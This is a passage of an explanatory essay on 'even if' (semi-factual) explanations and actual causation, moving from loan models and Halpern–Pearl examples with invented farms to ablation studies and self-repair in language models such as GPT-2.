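They use attributions, which divide a model's output for one case among its features. Imagine a path of small steps from the actual case (t = 0) to the imagined one (t = 1), and write φⱼ(t) for the contribution of feature j along the way. The trend of that contribution is

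Tⱼ = ∫₀¹ (dφⱼ/dt) dt = φⱼ(1) − φⱼ(0),

or simply its value at the end minus its value at the start. An informative semi-factual has to meet two conditions beyond the usual ones:

- **Key-feature weakening:** the key feature's trend is below some negative number ε.
- **Hidden-feature strengthening:** the contribution of another feature rises. The hidden feature is the one with the largest upward trend.

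Aryal and Keane compare the pattern to a seesaw. Their informative semi-factual algorithm (ISF) produces candidates with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of 50 cases over 100 generations. It favours large changes to the key feature and small changes to the others, and rejects cases that are implausible or get a different decision. It then places ten cases on a straight line between the original and each candidate and calculates the contributions at every step.

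In practice, the program measures a trend with Kendall's tau instead of the integral. It compares every pair of steps, subtracts the number of falls from the number of rises, and divides by the number of pairs. Tau ranges from −1 for a steady fall to +1 for a steady rise, and the key feature must have a tau below −0.3. The program tries every feature as the key feature and reports the candidate whose key feature has the strongest downward trend.

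Aryal and Keane took the semi-factuals behind their 89% figure from the best that existing methods produced, as judged by five standard measures. The share with the seesaw pattern was similar on every dataset:

| Dataset | Features | Semi-factuals examined | With the seesaw pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12 | 1,200 | 86% |
| Blood Alcohol | 5 | 400 | 90% |
| PIMA Diabetes | 8 | 100 | 92% |
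| Default Credit Card | 23 | 3,200 | 88% |
| German Credit | 20 | 400 | 90% |
| HELOC (home loans) | 20 | 2,000 | 91% |
| Lending Club | 8 | 3,000 | 90% |
| All | | 10,300 | 89% |

They then compared ISF with the best output of the eight methods on 38,223 cases from five of these datasets. ISF showed the pattern more often on all five, and almost always on four. It also changed fewer features, and its semi-factuals were more clearly in the right class. On most datasets they were also further from the original case and more plausible.

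ISF selects semi-factuals that show the pattern, so its near-perfect results mainly confirm that it works as designed. The older methods' result is more interesting because nobody designed them to produce the pattern. A feature that the model ignores contributes nothing at any step, so its contribution can't fall. At least 89% of these semi-factuals must therefore have a key feature that the model uses, and it would be wrong to conclude from any of those that the model ignores it.

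The evidence for a hidden feature is weaker. The program sets no minimum for how much another feature's contribution must rise, and tau measures how steady a rise is, not how large. If the contributions of the four other features in the Blood Alcohol data rose or fell at random, at least one would rise 94% of the time. Aryal and Keane also examined only the best semi-factuals, so they give no figure for poor ones to compare with the 89%.

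### Where a seesaw can come from

The bank's formula can show what makes one feature's contribution rise as another's falls. Suppose the bank has equal numbers of applicants of four kinds:

| | Rating 550 | Rating 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for $20,000 | 4.5, approved | 4.2, approved |
| Asks for $65,000 | 2.25, approved | 1.95, refused |

The score is a sum of terms, so a feature's contribution is its own term minus the average of that term. Mark's rating contributes 5.5 − 5.35 = 0.15, however much he borrows. When his loan goes from $20,000 to $65,000, the loan's contribution falls from 1.125 to −1.125, and no other feature's contribution rises to offset the drop.

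The decision behaves differently. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, so the average over the four kinds of applicant is 0.75. SHAP, the attribution method that Aryal and Keane use, reveals the features one at a time, records how the expected output changes, and averages over the possible orders. For Mark with a $65,000 loan, there are two orders:

- Revealing his rating first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25.
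- Revealing the loan first lowers it to 0.5, and his rating then raises it to 1, a gain of 0.5.

The average gain from the rating is 0.375. With a $20,000 loan, the same calculation gives gains of 0.25 and 0, and an average of 0.125. Here are all the contributions:

| Output | Feature | Loan of $20,000 | Loan of $65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Loan | 1.125 | −1.125 |
| Score | Rating | 0.15 | 0.15 |
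| Decision | Loan | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Decision | Rating | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Decision, main effects only | Loan | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Decision, main effects only | Rating | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two features don't interact in the score, but the threshold makes them interact in the decision. This produces the seesaw, since the lower rating leads to a refusal only with the larger loan. Aryal and Keane use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree has many thresholds, so some of the seesaws may come from the type of model rather than from anything about lending.

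The last two rows of the table raise a further problem. ISF uses only the "main effects" in the SHAP contributions, to see how each feature's influence changes independently of the others. Main effects leave out interactions between pairs of features, so the rating's contribution stays at 0.25 and the seesaw disappears. In this example, ISF would miss the feature it is meant to find. Interactions among three or more features can still change a main effect, but they are more complicated than a good rating making up for a large loan.

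A main effect can also change because the hidden feature's value changes. ISF keeps the other features close to their actual values, but not necessarily equal to them, and it changes every feature that differs as it moves along the line. Suppose it compares Mark with an imagined applicant who has a rating of 555 and asks for $65,000. The rating's contribution to the score then rises steadily from 0.15 to 0.2, which gives a tau of +1, so the program would find a full seesaw even though the formula has no interactions.

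### Testing the "because"

Attributions divide a model's output among its inputs. They don't show what would happen if an input changed, which you can find out only by changing it. In the table of four applicants, the bank approves $65,000 at a rating of 550 and refuses it at 520, but it approves $20,000 at either rating. So Mark's rating keeps the larger loan approved. Two extra runs of the model establish this, although the rating's contribution to the score never changes.

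The same test would be useful for ISF's explanations. In one example, Cora, who is 57, asked for $14,318 over 36 months, and the explanation is that the bank would have refused even $1,397 because of her age. People in a small study preferred explanations that included such a reason. But if the reason is right, the model should approve the $1,397 at some other age, and ISF doesn't check whether it would. If the model would refuse at every age, the reason given to Cora is false.

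An explanation should therefore give both the score and the decision, and name a feature that has passed this test. For Mark, it could read: "Even if you had asked for $65,000, we would have approved the loan. Your score would have fallen from 4.5 to 2.25, and we need more than 2. We would have refused if your rating had been 525 or less." If the key feature is the branch he visited, the explanation can simply give his unchanged score of 4.5.

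The extra information matters even more to applicants the bank rejects. Mary's score for $70,000 is −0.5. Asking for only $30,000 would raise it to 1.5, most of the way to the threshold, and she would then need a rating above 350 rather than 550. If the bank tells her only "Even if you had asked for only $30,000, we would have refused", the statement is true, but she could easily conclude from it that a smaller loan is no help.

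The test changes one other feature at a time, so it can miss a pair of obstacles like the acid soil and the lack of nitrogen in the small decision tree. If the bank also refused everyone with an unpaid debt, and Mary had one, the program would have to change her rating and the debt together to find out what kept her from getting the $30,000.

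## Causes that an unchanged outcome can hide

On the acid field, the extra nitrogen would have had no effect on that year's harvest. But an outcome can also stay the same when the key feature does influence it. This can happen when a backup is ready to take the feature's place, when another cause is already enough to produce the outcome, or when the change has two effects that cancel out. Three more invented farms illustrate these cases, with yields in tonnes per hectare.

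### Clover as a backup

A farmer grows wheat with clover between the rows. Clover can fix nitrogen, which means turning nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use. On this farm it does so only when nobody applies fertiliser. (Real clover fixes less nitrogen in rich soil, though seldom none.) Let F be 1 if the farmer applies fertiliser and C be 1 if the clover fixes nitrogen. Then

C = 1 − F, and
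Y = 5 if F or C is 1, and Y = 2 if both are 0.

This year the farmer applied fertiliser, the clover fixed no nitrogen, and the yield was 5 tonnes. Under the intervention do(F = 0), the clover fixes nitrogen and the yield is still 5 tonnes. So the statement "Even without fertiliser, the yield would have been 5 tonnes" is true, even though the fertiliser fed this year's crop.

To see what the fertiliser did, we have to remove it while keeping the clover inactive, as it actually was. This intervention, do(F = 0, C = 0), gives 2 tonnes. An agronomist could run roughly this test by leaving one strip of the field with neither clover nor fertiliser.

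In this structure, which philosophers call pre-emption, one cause produces the outcome and keeps a backup cause from doing so. In the earlier story about Suzy's rock, Billy was tying his shoes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the better-known version as a test case. In that version, Billy throws a rock at the same bottle. Suzy and Billy both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first. The bottle would have shattered even if she had not thrown, but almost everyone still says her throw shattered it.

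### The Halpern–Pearl definition, step by step

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 to deal with cases like this one. An actual cause is something that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion, as opposed to something that tends to bring about outcomes of that kind. In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

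1. X really had the value x, and the outcome really happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values. W can be empty.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. If X is a group of variables, no smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

The fertiliser meets all three conditions. It meets the first because the farmer applied it and the yield was 5. For the second, W contains only the clover's activity, and the yield falls to 2 when we hold that at 0 and remove the fertiliser. The third always holds for a single variable. In the rock example, W contains the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

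Sowing the clover fails the test. Without the clover, the fertiliser would still have fed the crop, and the yield would not have fallen whichever actual facts we held fixed. Similarly, Billy's throw fails because Suzy's rock hit the bottle.

When W is empty, the second condition is just Lewis's simple test, that the outcome would not have happened but for the cause. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. Halpern proves that any single event that passes it is an actual cause under all versions of the definition. Galles and Pearl's definition of causal irrelevance also holds other variables fixed, but at any values, because it concerns every possible case.

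The first version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, from 2001, also allowed other variables to be held at values they did not actually have, so it counted some strange things as causes. Suppose that a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The definition made A's loading a cause of the death, because it allowed the assumption that B had shot and C had not. A 2005 revision excluded this case, but other counterexamples followed. Halpern's 2015 version excludes it more simply, since it allows other variables to be held only at their actual values.

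### The same equations with poisoned coffee

Halpern also describes a case where his definition seems to give the wrong answer. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim drinks it and survives. If we hold the poison fixed and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so under his definition the antidote is an actual cause of the victim's survival. That seems unreasonable, because the antidote only neutralised a danger that would not have existed without it.

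The equations are the same as for the clover farm. Let F be 1 if the coffee contains the antidote, and let C be 1 if it contains no poison. Then C = 1 − F, and the victim survives if F or C is 1. The equations cannot explain why the fertiliser should count as a cause of the harvest when the antidote is not a cause of the survival.

Halpern's remedy is to rank situations by how normal they are and ignore any imagined situation less normal than the actual one. An assassin who uses poison without the antidote contradicts the story. Clover that fixes no nitrogen in unfertilised soil also breaks its equation, but a farmer might think it quite ordinary after a cold spring. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that causality must involve more than structural equations. A program that searches for actual causes therefore needs somebody's judgement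 about what is normal, or it will sometimes report causes that people reject.

### Manure and mineral fertiliser together

On another farm, the farmer spreads both manure and mineral fertiliser, and either one supplies all the nitrogen that the crop can use.

| Manure | Mineral fertiliser | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | 5 |
| No | No | 2 |

"Even without manure, the yield would have been 5" and "even without mineral fertiliser, the yield would have been 5" are both true. But a farmer who believes both statements and gives up both sources will lose 3 tonnes per hectare, because in this case each source is causally inert only while the other is present.

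As with the small decision tree, a semi-factual can be true of each feature alone but false of all of them together. It can also be true of every larger group short of the full set. If a field had ten sources of nitrogen, each sufficient on its own, there would be 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to remove one or more of them. The yield would fall only if all ten were removed and would stay the same in the other 1,022 cases.

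Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock 2003) discusses a standard case, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and both bullets pierce the heart at the same moment. Halpern uses a forest fire in which a lightning strike and an arsonist's match were each enough to burn the forest down. Under his 2015 definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each by itself is only "part of a cause". If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself. Under the two earlier versions, each is a cause in both situations. Halpern thinks one can argue for either treatment, though only the 2015 version distinguishes the two kinds of fire.

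Elections show how large such a group can be. Suppose one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. If seven of the 17 voters had switched sides, the candidate would still have won by 10 to 9, but eight switches would have reversed the result. Any eight of the 17 votes therefore form a cause of the victory, although "even if you had voted the other way, the result would have been the same" is true of every voter.

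A single member of the group may be enough for an explanation. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) consider two arsonists, each of whom is a cause of the fire under the older definition. Naming one arsonist explains the fire if either match was enough, but if the fire needed both, people will still ask who the accomplice was. On this view, "your yield was 5 because you used manure" is a fair explanation on the farm with two sources, even though the yield would have been 5 without manure.

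### Why the yields alone cannot distinguish the two farms

The table for manure and mineral fertiliser also fits the first farm if "clover sown" replaces "manure". Sowing clover, applying fertiliser or doing both gives 5 tonnes, and doing neither gives 2. An experiment that only adds or removes the two sources and weighs the grain can't show whether they act together or one is a backup for the other. To distinguish these cases, someone has to check whether the clover was fixing nitrogen.

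Halpern makes the same point about the rocks. A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle has the same form as the forest-fire model, so Suzy's and Billy's throws have the same role in it. Their roles differ only once the model also includes a variable for whose rock hit.

Adding variables can also change what counts as a cause of the fire. Suppose we add a variable that is 1 if there was a match but no lightning, and the forest burns if this variable is 1 or there was lightning. The lightning is now a cause, and the match is neither a cause nor part of one. Halpern regards this as a strength because the choice of variables expresses which details we care about. It is less desirable in an automatic explanation, since two programmers could model the same fire differently and get different causes.

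Quantities matter too, because two sources may not each be enough. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill them:

| Fatal amount | Without A's 100 kg | Without B's 60 kg | Cause under the 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Fish live | Fish live | Each company |
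| 80 kg | Fish live | Fish die | Company A |
| 50 kg | Fish die | Fish die | Both companies together |

"Even if B had dumped nothing, the fish would have died" is true for both of the lower amounts, but B is part of the cause at 50 kilograms and not at 80. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause at 80 kilograms too, and suggests that a measure of blame would suit this purpose better than a definition of cause.

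### Nitrogen that raises and lowers the yield

On the last farm, extra nitrogen helps the crop grow but also makes it taller and more likely to fall over, which farmers call lodging. From 120 kilograms per hectare upwards, each extra kilogram adds 0.02 tonnes through growth and loses 0.02 tonnes through lodging. If L is the loss from lodging, then for N of at least 120

L = 0.02 × (N − 120), and
Y = 5 + 0.02 × (N − 120) − L.

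The farmer applies 120 kilograms of nitrogen and harvests 5 tonnes. Doubling that would add 2.4 tonnes of growth but lose 2.4 tonnes to lodging, so the yield would still be 5 tonnes. If something prevented the lodging, such as a variety with shorter, stronger stems, the yield would be 7.4 tonnes.

Testing more amounts would not help the farmer, because every amount from 120 kilograms upwards gives 5 tonnes. The response looks just like the plateau on the acid field, although that field needs lime and this crop needs stronger stems. On the field with the hump-shaped response, by contrast, trying 180 kilograms would have shown that nitrogen matters.

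The total effect of a change is its effect along all causal routes. Here it is the yield at 240 kilograms minus the yield at 120, or 5 − 5 = 0 tonnes. The direct effect is the effect with the intermediate variables held fixed. With the loss from lodging held at zero, it is 7.4 − 5 = 2.4 tonnes. The indirect effect, through lodging alone, is −2.4 tonnes.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes two ways to hold an intermediate variable fixed. The researcher chooses its value for a controlled direct effect, while for a natural direct effect it keeps the value it would have had without the change. On this farm, both effects are 2.4 tonnes because the effect of nitrogen on growth doesn't depend on the amount of lodging.

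They can differ when one variable alters the effect of another. Pearl imagines a drug that works only with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. If we keep the patient's aspirin at its level without the drug, which is zero, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If we fix the aspirin at a normal dose instead, the drug cures the patient. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug's total effect is a cure. So direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect, although they do on the farm.

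### Hesslow's birth-control pills

The philosopher Germund Hesslow published the classic example of opposing effects in 1976. Birth-control pills can cause thrombosis, a blood clot in a vessel, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can also cause it. Hitchcock explains that the pills lowered the overall risk among young, fertile, sexually active women who do not smoke.

The balance between the pill's two effects on thrombosis can shift. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the pill directly causes 4 thromboses per 10,000 women and prevents all pregnancies, and that pregnancy causes 20 thromboses per 10,000 pregnant women.

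| Women who would otherwise become pregnant | Cases caused directly | Cases prevented | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 more |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | None |
| 40% | 4 | 8 | 4 fewer |

In the middle row, the pill causes a thrombosis in four women and prevents one in four others, so it is true that "even if these women had not taken the pill, there would have been just as many thromboses."

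The direct effect is the same in every row, while the total effect depends on how many women would become pregnant. Pearl considers the direct effect more useful for science because it carries over from one society to another. But a woman choosing whether to take the pill needs to know the total effect. Hitchcock imagines Carla, who is likely to become pregnant. She refuses the pill for fear of thrombosis and so increases her risk of it. A manufacturer, however, could not use the total effect to excuse refusing to make a safer pill.

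Hesslow used the example against theories on which a cause must make its effect more probable, including Patrick Suppes's. *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1978) replied that Suppes's theory could handle the example.

### A loan decision with two routes

Opposing effects can also hide bias. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe a lender whose decisions depend on gender in two ways. Gender affects applicants' salaries, and the lender also considers men less likely to repay.

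Suppose the score is the salary in thousands of dollars plus a reliability rating, and the bank approves loans that score 75 or more. A woman with a salary of $50,000 and a rating of 30 scores 80. Had she been a man, she would have earned $60,000 and had a rating of 20, and would still have scored 80. So "Even if you had been a man, we would have approved the loan" is true. But a man with her salary and a rating of 20 would score only 70, and the bank would refuse him.

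Pearl quotes a 1996 American appeals court ruling on workplace discrimination. The court said the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". This question is about the direct effect of race or sex, so a total effect of zero would not settle it.

As in the earlier example of halved income, the answer depends on whether the applicant's other details also change, so an "even if" explanation about gender should state which ones changed.

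### Must a cause make a difference?

The three farms are a problem for the view that an effect must depend on its cause. Lewis held a version of this view, but he had an answer for some cases of pre-emption because he required only a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. On the clover farm, nitrogen from the fertiliser reached the roots only because the farmer applied the fertiliser. If the nitrogen had not reached the roots, the clover would still have been inactive because the farmer had applied fertiliser, and the yield would have been 2. So there is a chain from the fertiliser to the harvest, although the harvest does not depend directly on the fertiliser.

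Collins, Hall and Paul explain in *Counterfactuals and Causation* why this does not work for Suzy. If her rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have shattered the bottle. The shattering therefore does not depend on any intermediate event that could link it to her throw.

Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken slightly later, so her throw did make a difference to when it broke. But Collins and colleagues describe a case in which a cause doesn't affect even the timing. Two signals race towards a neuron, and the first to arrive makes it fire. That signal also slows the other by exactly enough that, without the first signal, the second would have made the neuron fire at the same moment, so nothing about the firing depends on the signal that caused it.

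Using chains creates another problem, because any cause of a cause then counts as a cause of the final effect. In an example Hitchcock takes from Ellery Eells, a power cut starts a university's backup generator, which keeps the library lights on. Few people would say that the power cut caused the lights to be on.

The Halpern–Pearl definition still requires a cause to make a difference, but the difference can appear when some actual facts are held fixed. Suzy's throw therefore counts as a cause without a chain of dependence. For overdetermination, Lewis accepted that neither soldier's shot was a cause by itself, though the two together were. Michael McDermott and others consider this a defect because they think each soldier caused the death.

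Other philosophers do not require a cause to make a difference to the outcome. They look for a physical connection between the two, such as a transfer of energy. This suits the clover farm, since nitrogen from the fertiliser ended up in the wheat. Collins and colleagues object that such theories are of little use for everyday causes. When Suzy kisses Billy and he blushes, we learn little by tracing the energy that passes between them. Absences are also difficult to explain this way. A gardener who forgets to water the flowers has no physical contact with them, yet many people would say that the neglect killed the flowers.

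Hitchcock thinks that much of this dispute has no answer because there is no single causal relation to argue about. In one of his examples, a captain shouts "fire!" to an assistant, who shoots. The intended victim hears the order, ducks and survives. Hitchcock found that colleagues with a clear opinion were evenly divided on whether the order caused the victim to survive, and that some changed their minds when they heard the details in a different sequence. The colleagues agreed on what would have happened without the order and what would have happened if the victim had not ducked. Settling the remaining question would not help anyone to explain the survival, decide what to do or assign praise.

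He concedes that experts can disagree even when a question has an answer. He claims that several relations deserve study, including belonging to a chain of events that leads to the outcome, having an effect along one route, and having an effect overall. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some authors now take a similarly pluralist view of actual causation.

For "even if" explanations, Hitchcock's approach seems more useful. The clover farmer can save money by skipping fertiliser next year, provided the clover is healthy, and needs only the total effect to know this. Someone who wants to know what fed this year's crop needs the actual cause, and a plant breeder deciding whether stronger stems would be worthwhile needs the direct effect. "Fertiliser does not matter" would be a good answer for the farmer but not for the other two.

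### Recent work on finding actual causes

Halpern and Pass have restated the definition without structural equations. Roughly, A is a cause of B if both are true and there is another true statement C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C still true. A must also contain nothing superfluous. On the clover farm, C is "the clover fixed no nitrogen". The new version applies to any theory of what would have happened, and A can be a more complicated claim, such as one about what somebody believes. When limited to simple statements about the values of variables, the new version agrees with the 2015 definition.

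Finding the causes is a separate problem. Halpern showed that even checking whether one event is an actual cause is NP-complete. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), Woydt, Kersting and colleagues present the first method guaranteed to list every actual cause of an outcome and nothing else. It works backwards from the outcomes that did not happen to the settings that would have produced them. Its running time can grow exponentially, and they tested it on random models with up to 15 variables. They also note that the counterfactual explanations common in explainable AI rely on the but-for test and so miss pre-emption and overdetermination. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers approximate methods whose precision the user can adjust.

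*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the definition to neural networks. In its running example, a network rates an applicant's risk of default at 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or above as high risk. The applicant has five yes-or-no features, including high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, and a structural causal model describes how some affect others. To test one feature, the program changes it and lets each of the other four either change in response or keep its actual value. This gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the feature is a cause if any of them brings the risk below 0.5.

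In the experiments, 68.7% of the cases had more than one minimal cause, so an explanation that gives only one will often leave out others. On data from the American food assistance programme SNAP, ignoring the dependencies between inputs more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model. These results assume that the causal model is right. The method also handles only yes-or-no features, and it solved problems with up to 28 of them within three minutes each.

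If a model's inputs do not affect one another, changing one input cannot activate another as a backup or have an opposing effect through another, though both can happen among the parts inside a neural network. Overdetermination can still hide a cause, as with Susan's grades and home town in the college example.

Each of the three farms needs a different extra test:

| Structure | True "even if" sentence | False conclusion | Test that exposes the cause |
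|---|---|---|---|
| Backup cause | Even without fertiliser, the yield would have been 5. | Fertiliser did not feed this crop. | Remove the fertiliser and keep the clover inactive, as it actually was: the yield is 2. |
| Joint causes | Even without manure, the yield would have been 5; even without mineral fertiliser, it would have been 5. | The farmer can give up both. | Remove both together: the yield is 2. |
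| Cancelling effects | Even with twice the nitrogen, the yield would have been 5. | Extra nitrogen does nothing to the crop. | Double the nitrogen and prevent lodging: the yield is 7.4. |

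## "Even if" tests inside language models

The parts of a language model affect one another, unlike the inputs of most loan models. To find out what a part does, researchers often remove it and run the model again. If the output stays the same, they have a semi-factual: "even if this part had been missing, the model would have given the same answer." The part may still do something, because backups, joint causes and cancelling effects can each keep the output the same. Researchers have found all three inside language models.

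### Removing an attention head

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which computes an update from the current lists and adds it to them. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

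An attention head gives each token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If sⱼ is the weight of token j and vⱼ is the information that the head would copy from it, then

output = s₁ × v₁ + s₂ × v₂ + … + sₙ × vₙ.

Ablating the head means overwriting this output before the later layers use it. The replacement can be zeros, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on an unrelated text. This is the intervention do(output = replacement), and everything after the head runs as usual.

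### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences that mention two people. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary". The right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

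Wang and colleagues gave the name "name movers" to the three attention heads that did most to write the correct name into the output. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated people, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to supply the name. They called the eight of these with the strongest direct influence "backup name movers".

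So "even if the name movers had been missing, the model would have answered Mary" is true, although the name movers were supplying the name. The clover farm had the same structure, and the test there was to remove the fertiliser while keeping the clover inactive. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the equivalent test on GPT-2 in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backup heads at their ordinary outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7.

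Two other heads also compensate. They normally lower the right name's score, but they lower it less once the name movers are removed. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), these two heads account for 39% of the compensation in this task.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether their circuit, a set of 26 heads that performs most of the task by itself, included every head that matters. If the circuit were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do similar damage. This held for most of the sets of heads they tried. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference, so parts of the model outside the circuit can still perform much of the task when those heads are removed.

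### How much of the damage is repaired

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

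In one study, researchers ablated whole attention layers while a language model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the ablation's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with its total effect, which includes the responses of later layers. When they ablated middle layers, these responses made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. Some of this recovery came from later attention layers that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs, which usually lower the logit of the preferred answer but lowered it less after the ablation.

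Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

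Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final list of numbers by a measure of the list's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number. Suppose a logit is 15, including 0.5 from the head, and removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, only 0.21 lower, although no other part of the model has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

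Another part comes from neurons that cancel what earlier components have written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's total effect is only 0.3, because removing the head also removes the subtraction. The nitrogen had opposing effects in the same way, since it both fed the crop and made it fall over.

An unchanged output after an ablation therefore shows only something about the total effect, namely that the model can do without this part on this text. Learning what the part was contributing requires also freezing the later parts and the divisor at their ordinary values. Even then, Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can put a model into a state that no real text would produce, especially if the replacement is zeros. Some self-repair may be a side effect of such states.

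### Does the model react to the loss?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating parts were already counteracting the removed part, and that removing it merely releases them. On this account, the word "repair" is misleading because it suggests that something switches on when a part fails.

They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the value of these core neurons by degrees, and measured each change as a dose:

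λ = 2 × (m − v) ÷ Δ.

Here v is the neuron's new value, m is the midpoint between its values on a statement and on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and Δ is its value on the matching statement minus its value on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the matching statement.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. Then m is 2, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2. This pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does, even if the researcher thinks of it as switching the neuron off. The same replacement is a different dose for each pair of statements, which may explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw.

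Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of a later part to the verdict followed roughly a straight line:

contribution = a + γ × λ.

If a is −1 and γ is also −1, the part contributes −2 in an ordinary run and −1 at a dose of 0. An ablation study would record this change as a repair of 1, although the part follows the same rule in both runs. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at the half doses fairly well, although another smooth curve might have too.

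Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely, and this one rests mostly on one task with a one-word answer. But seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the Mary-and-John task also followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' results fit this fairly well, since the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the ablation and responded more as more name movers were removed.

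Parts of a model often oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running lists, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for additions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, so each layer partly undoes what the previous one added. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so this opposition can't explain the backup heads there.

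### Breaking a working model and mending a broken one

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show why it helps to test a part in two directions. A researcher can run the model on the original text and give one part its value from an altered text, or run it on the altered text and give one part its original value. Consider an output that is 1 when the model succeeds and 0 when it fails, and two parts that both work on the original text and both fail on the altered one:

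| How the output depends on the parts | Effect of breaking one part | Effect of mending one part |
|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 0 |
| The model doesn't use the tested part | 0 | 0 |

Mending a part can distinguish the first row from the last, which breaking it can't do, but mending doesn't reveal the part's role in the second row. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two effects the interaction, which is −1 in the first row and 1 in the second. In GPT-2, a negative interaction makes the backup heads look unimportant when someone breaks them one at a time. Mending misses other heads, such as those that detect a repeated name, because they help only when further heads are also working.

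The agreement between the two tests also depends on the choice of altered text. When the researchers swapped the two names in the Mary-and-John sentences, the tests ranked GPT-2 small's heads in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. With three random names the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

### Removing several parts together

Testing every combination of parts is impractical. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible groups of three heads, and newer models have far more heads. Gong and colleagues reduce the work by starting from a group that someone already knows to be important. They measure the effect of ablating each other head twice, once with the known group in place and once without it, and look for the heads whose effect grows most:

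growth = effect without the group − effect with the group.

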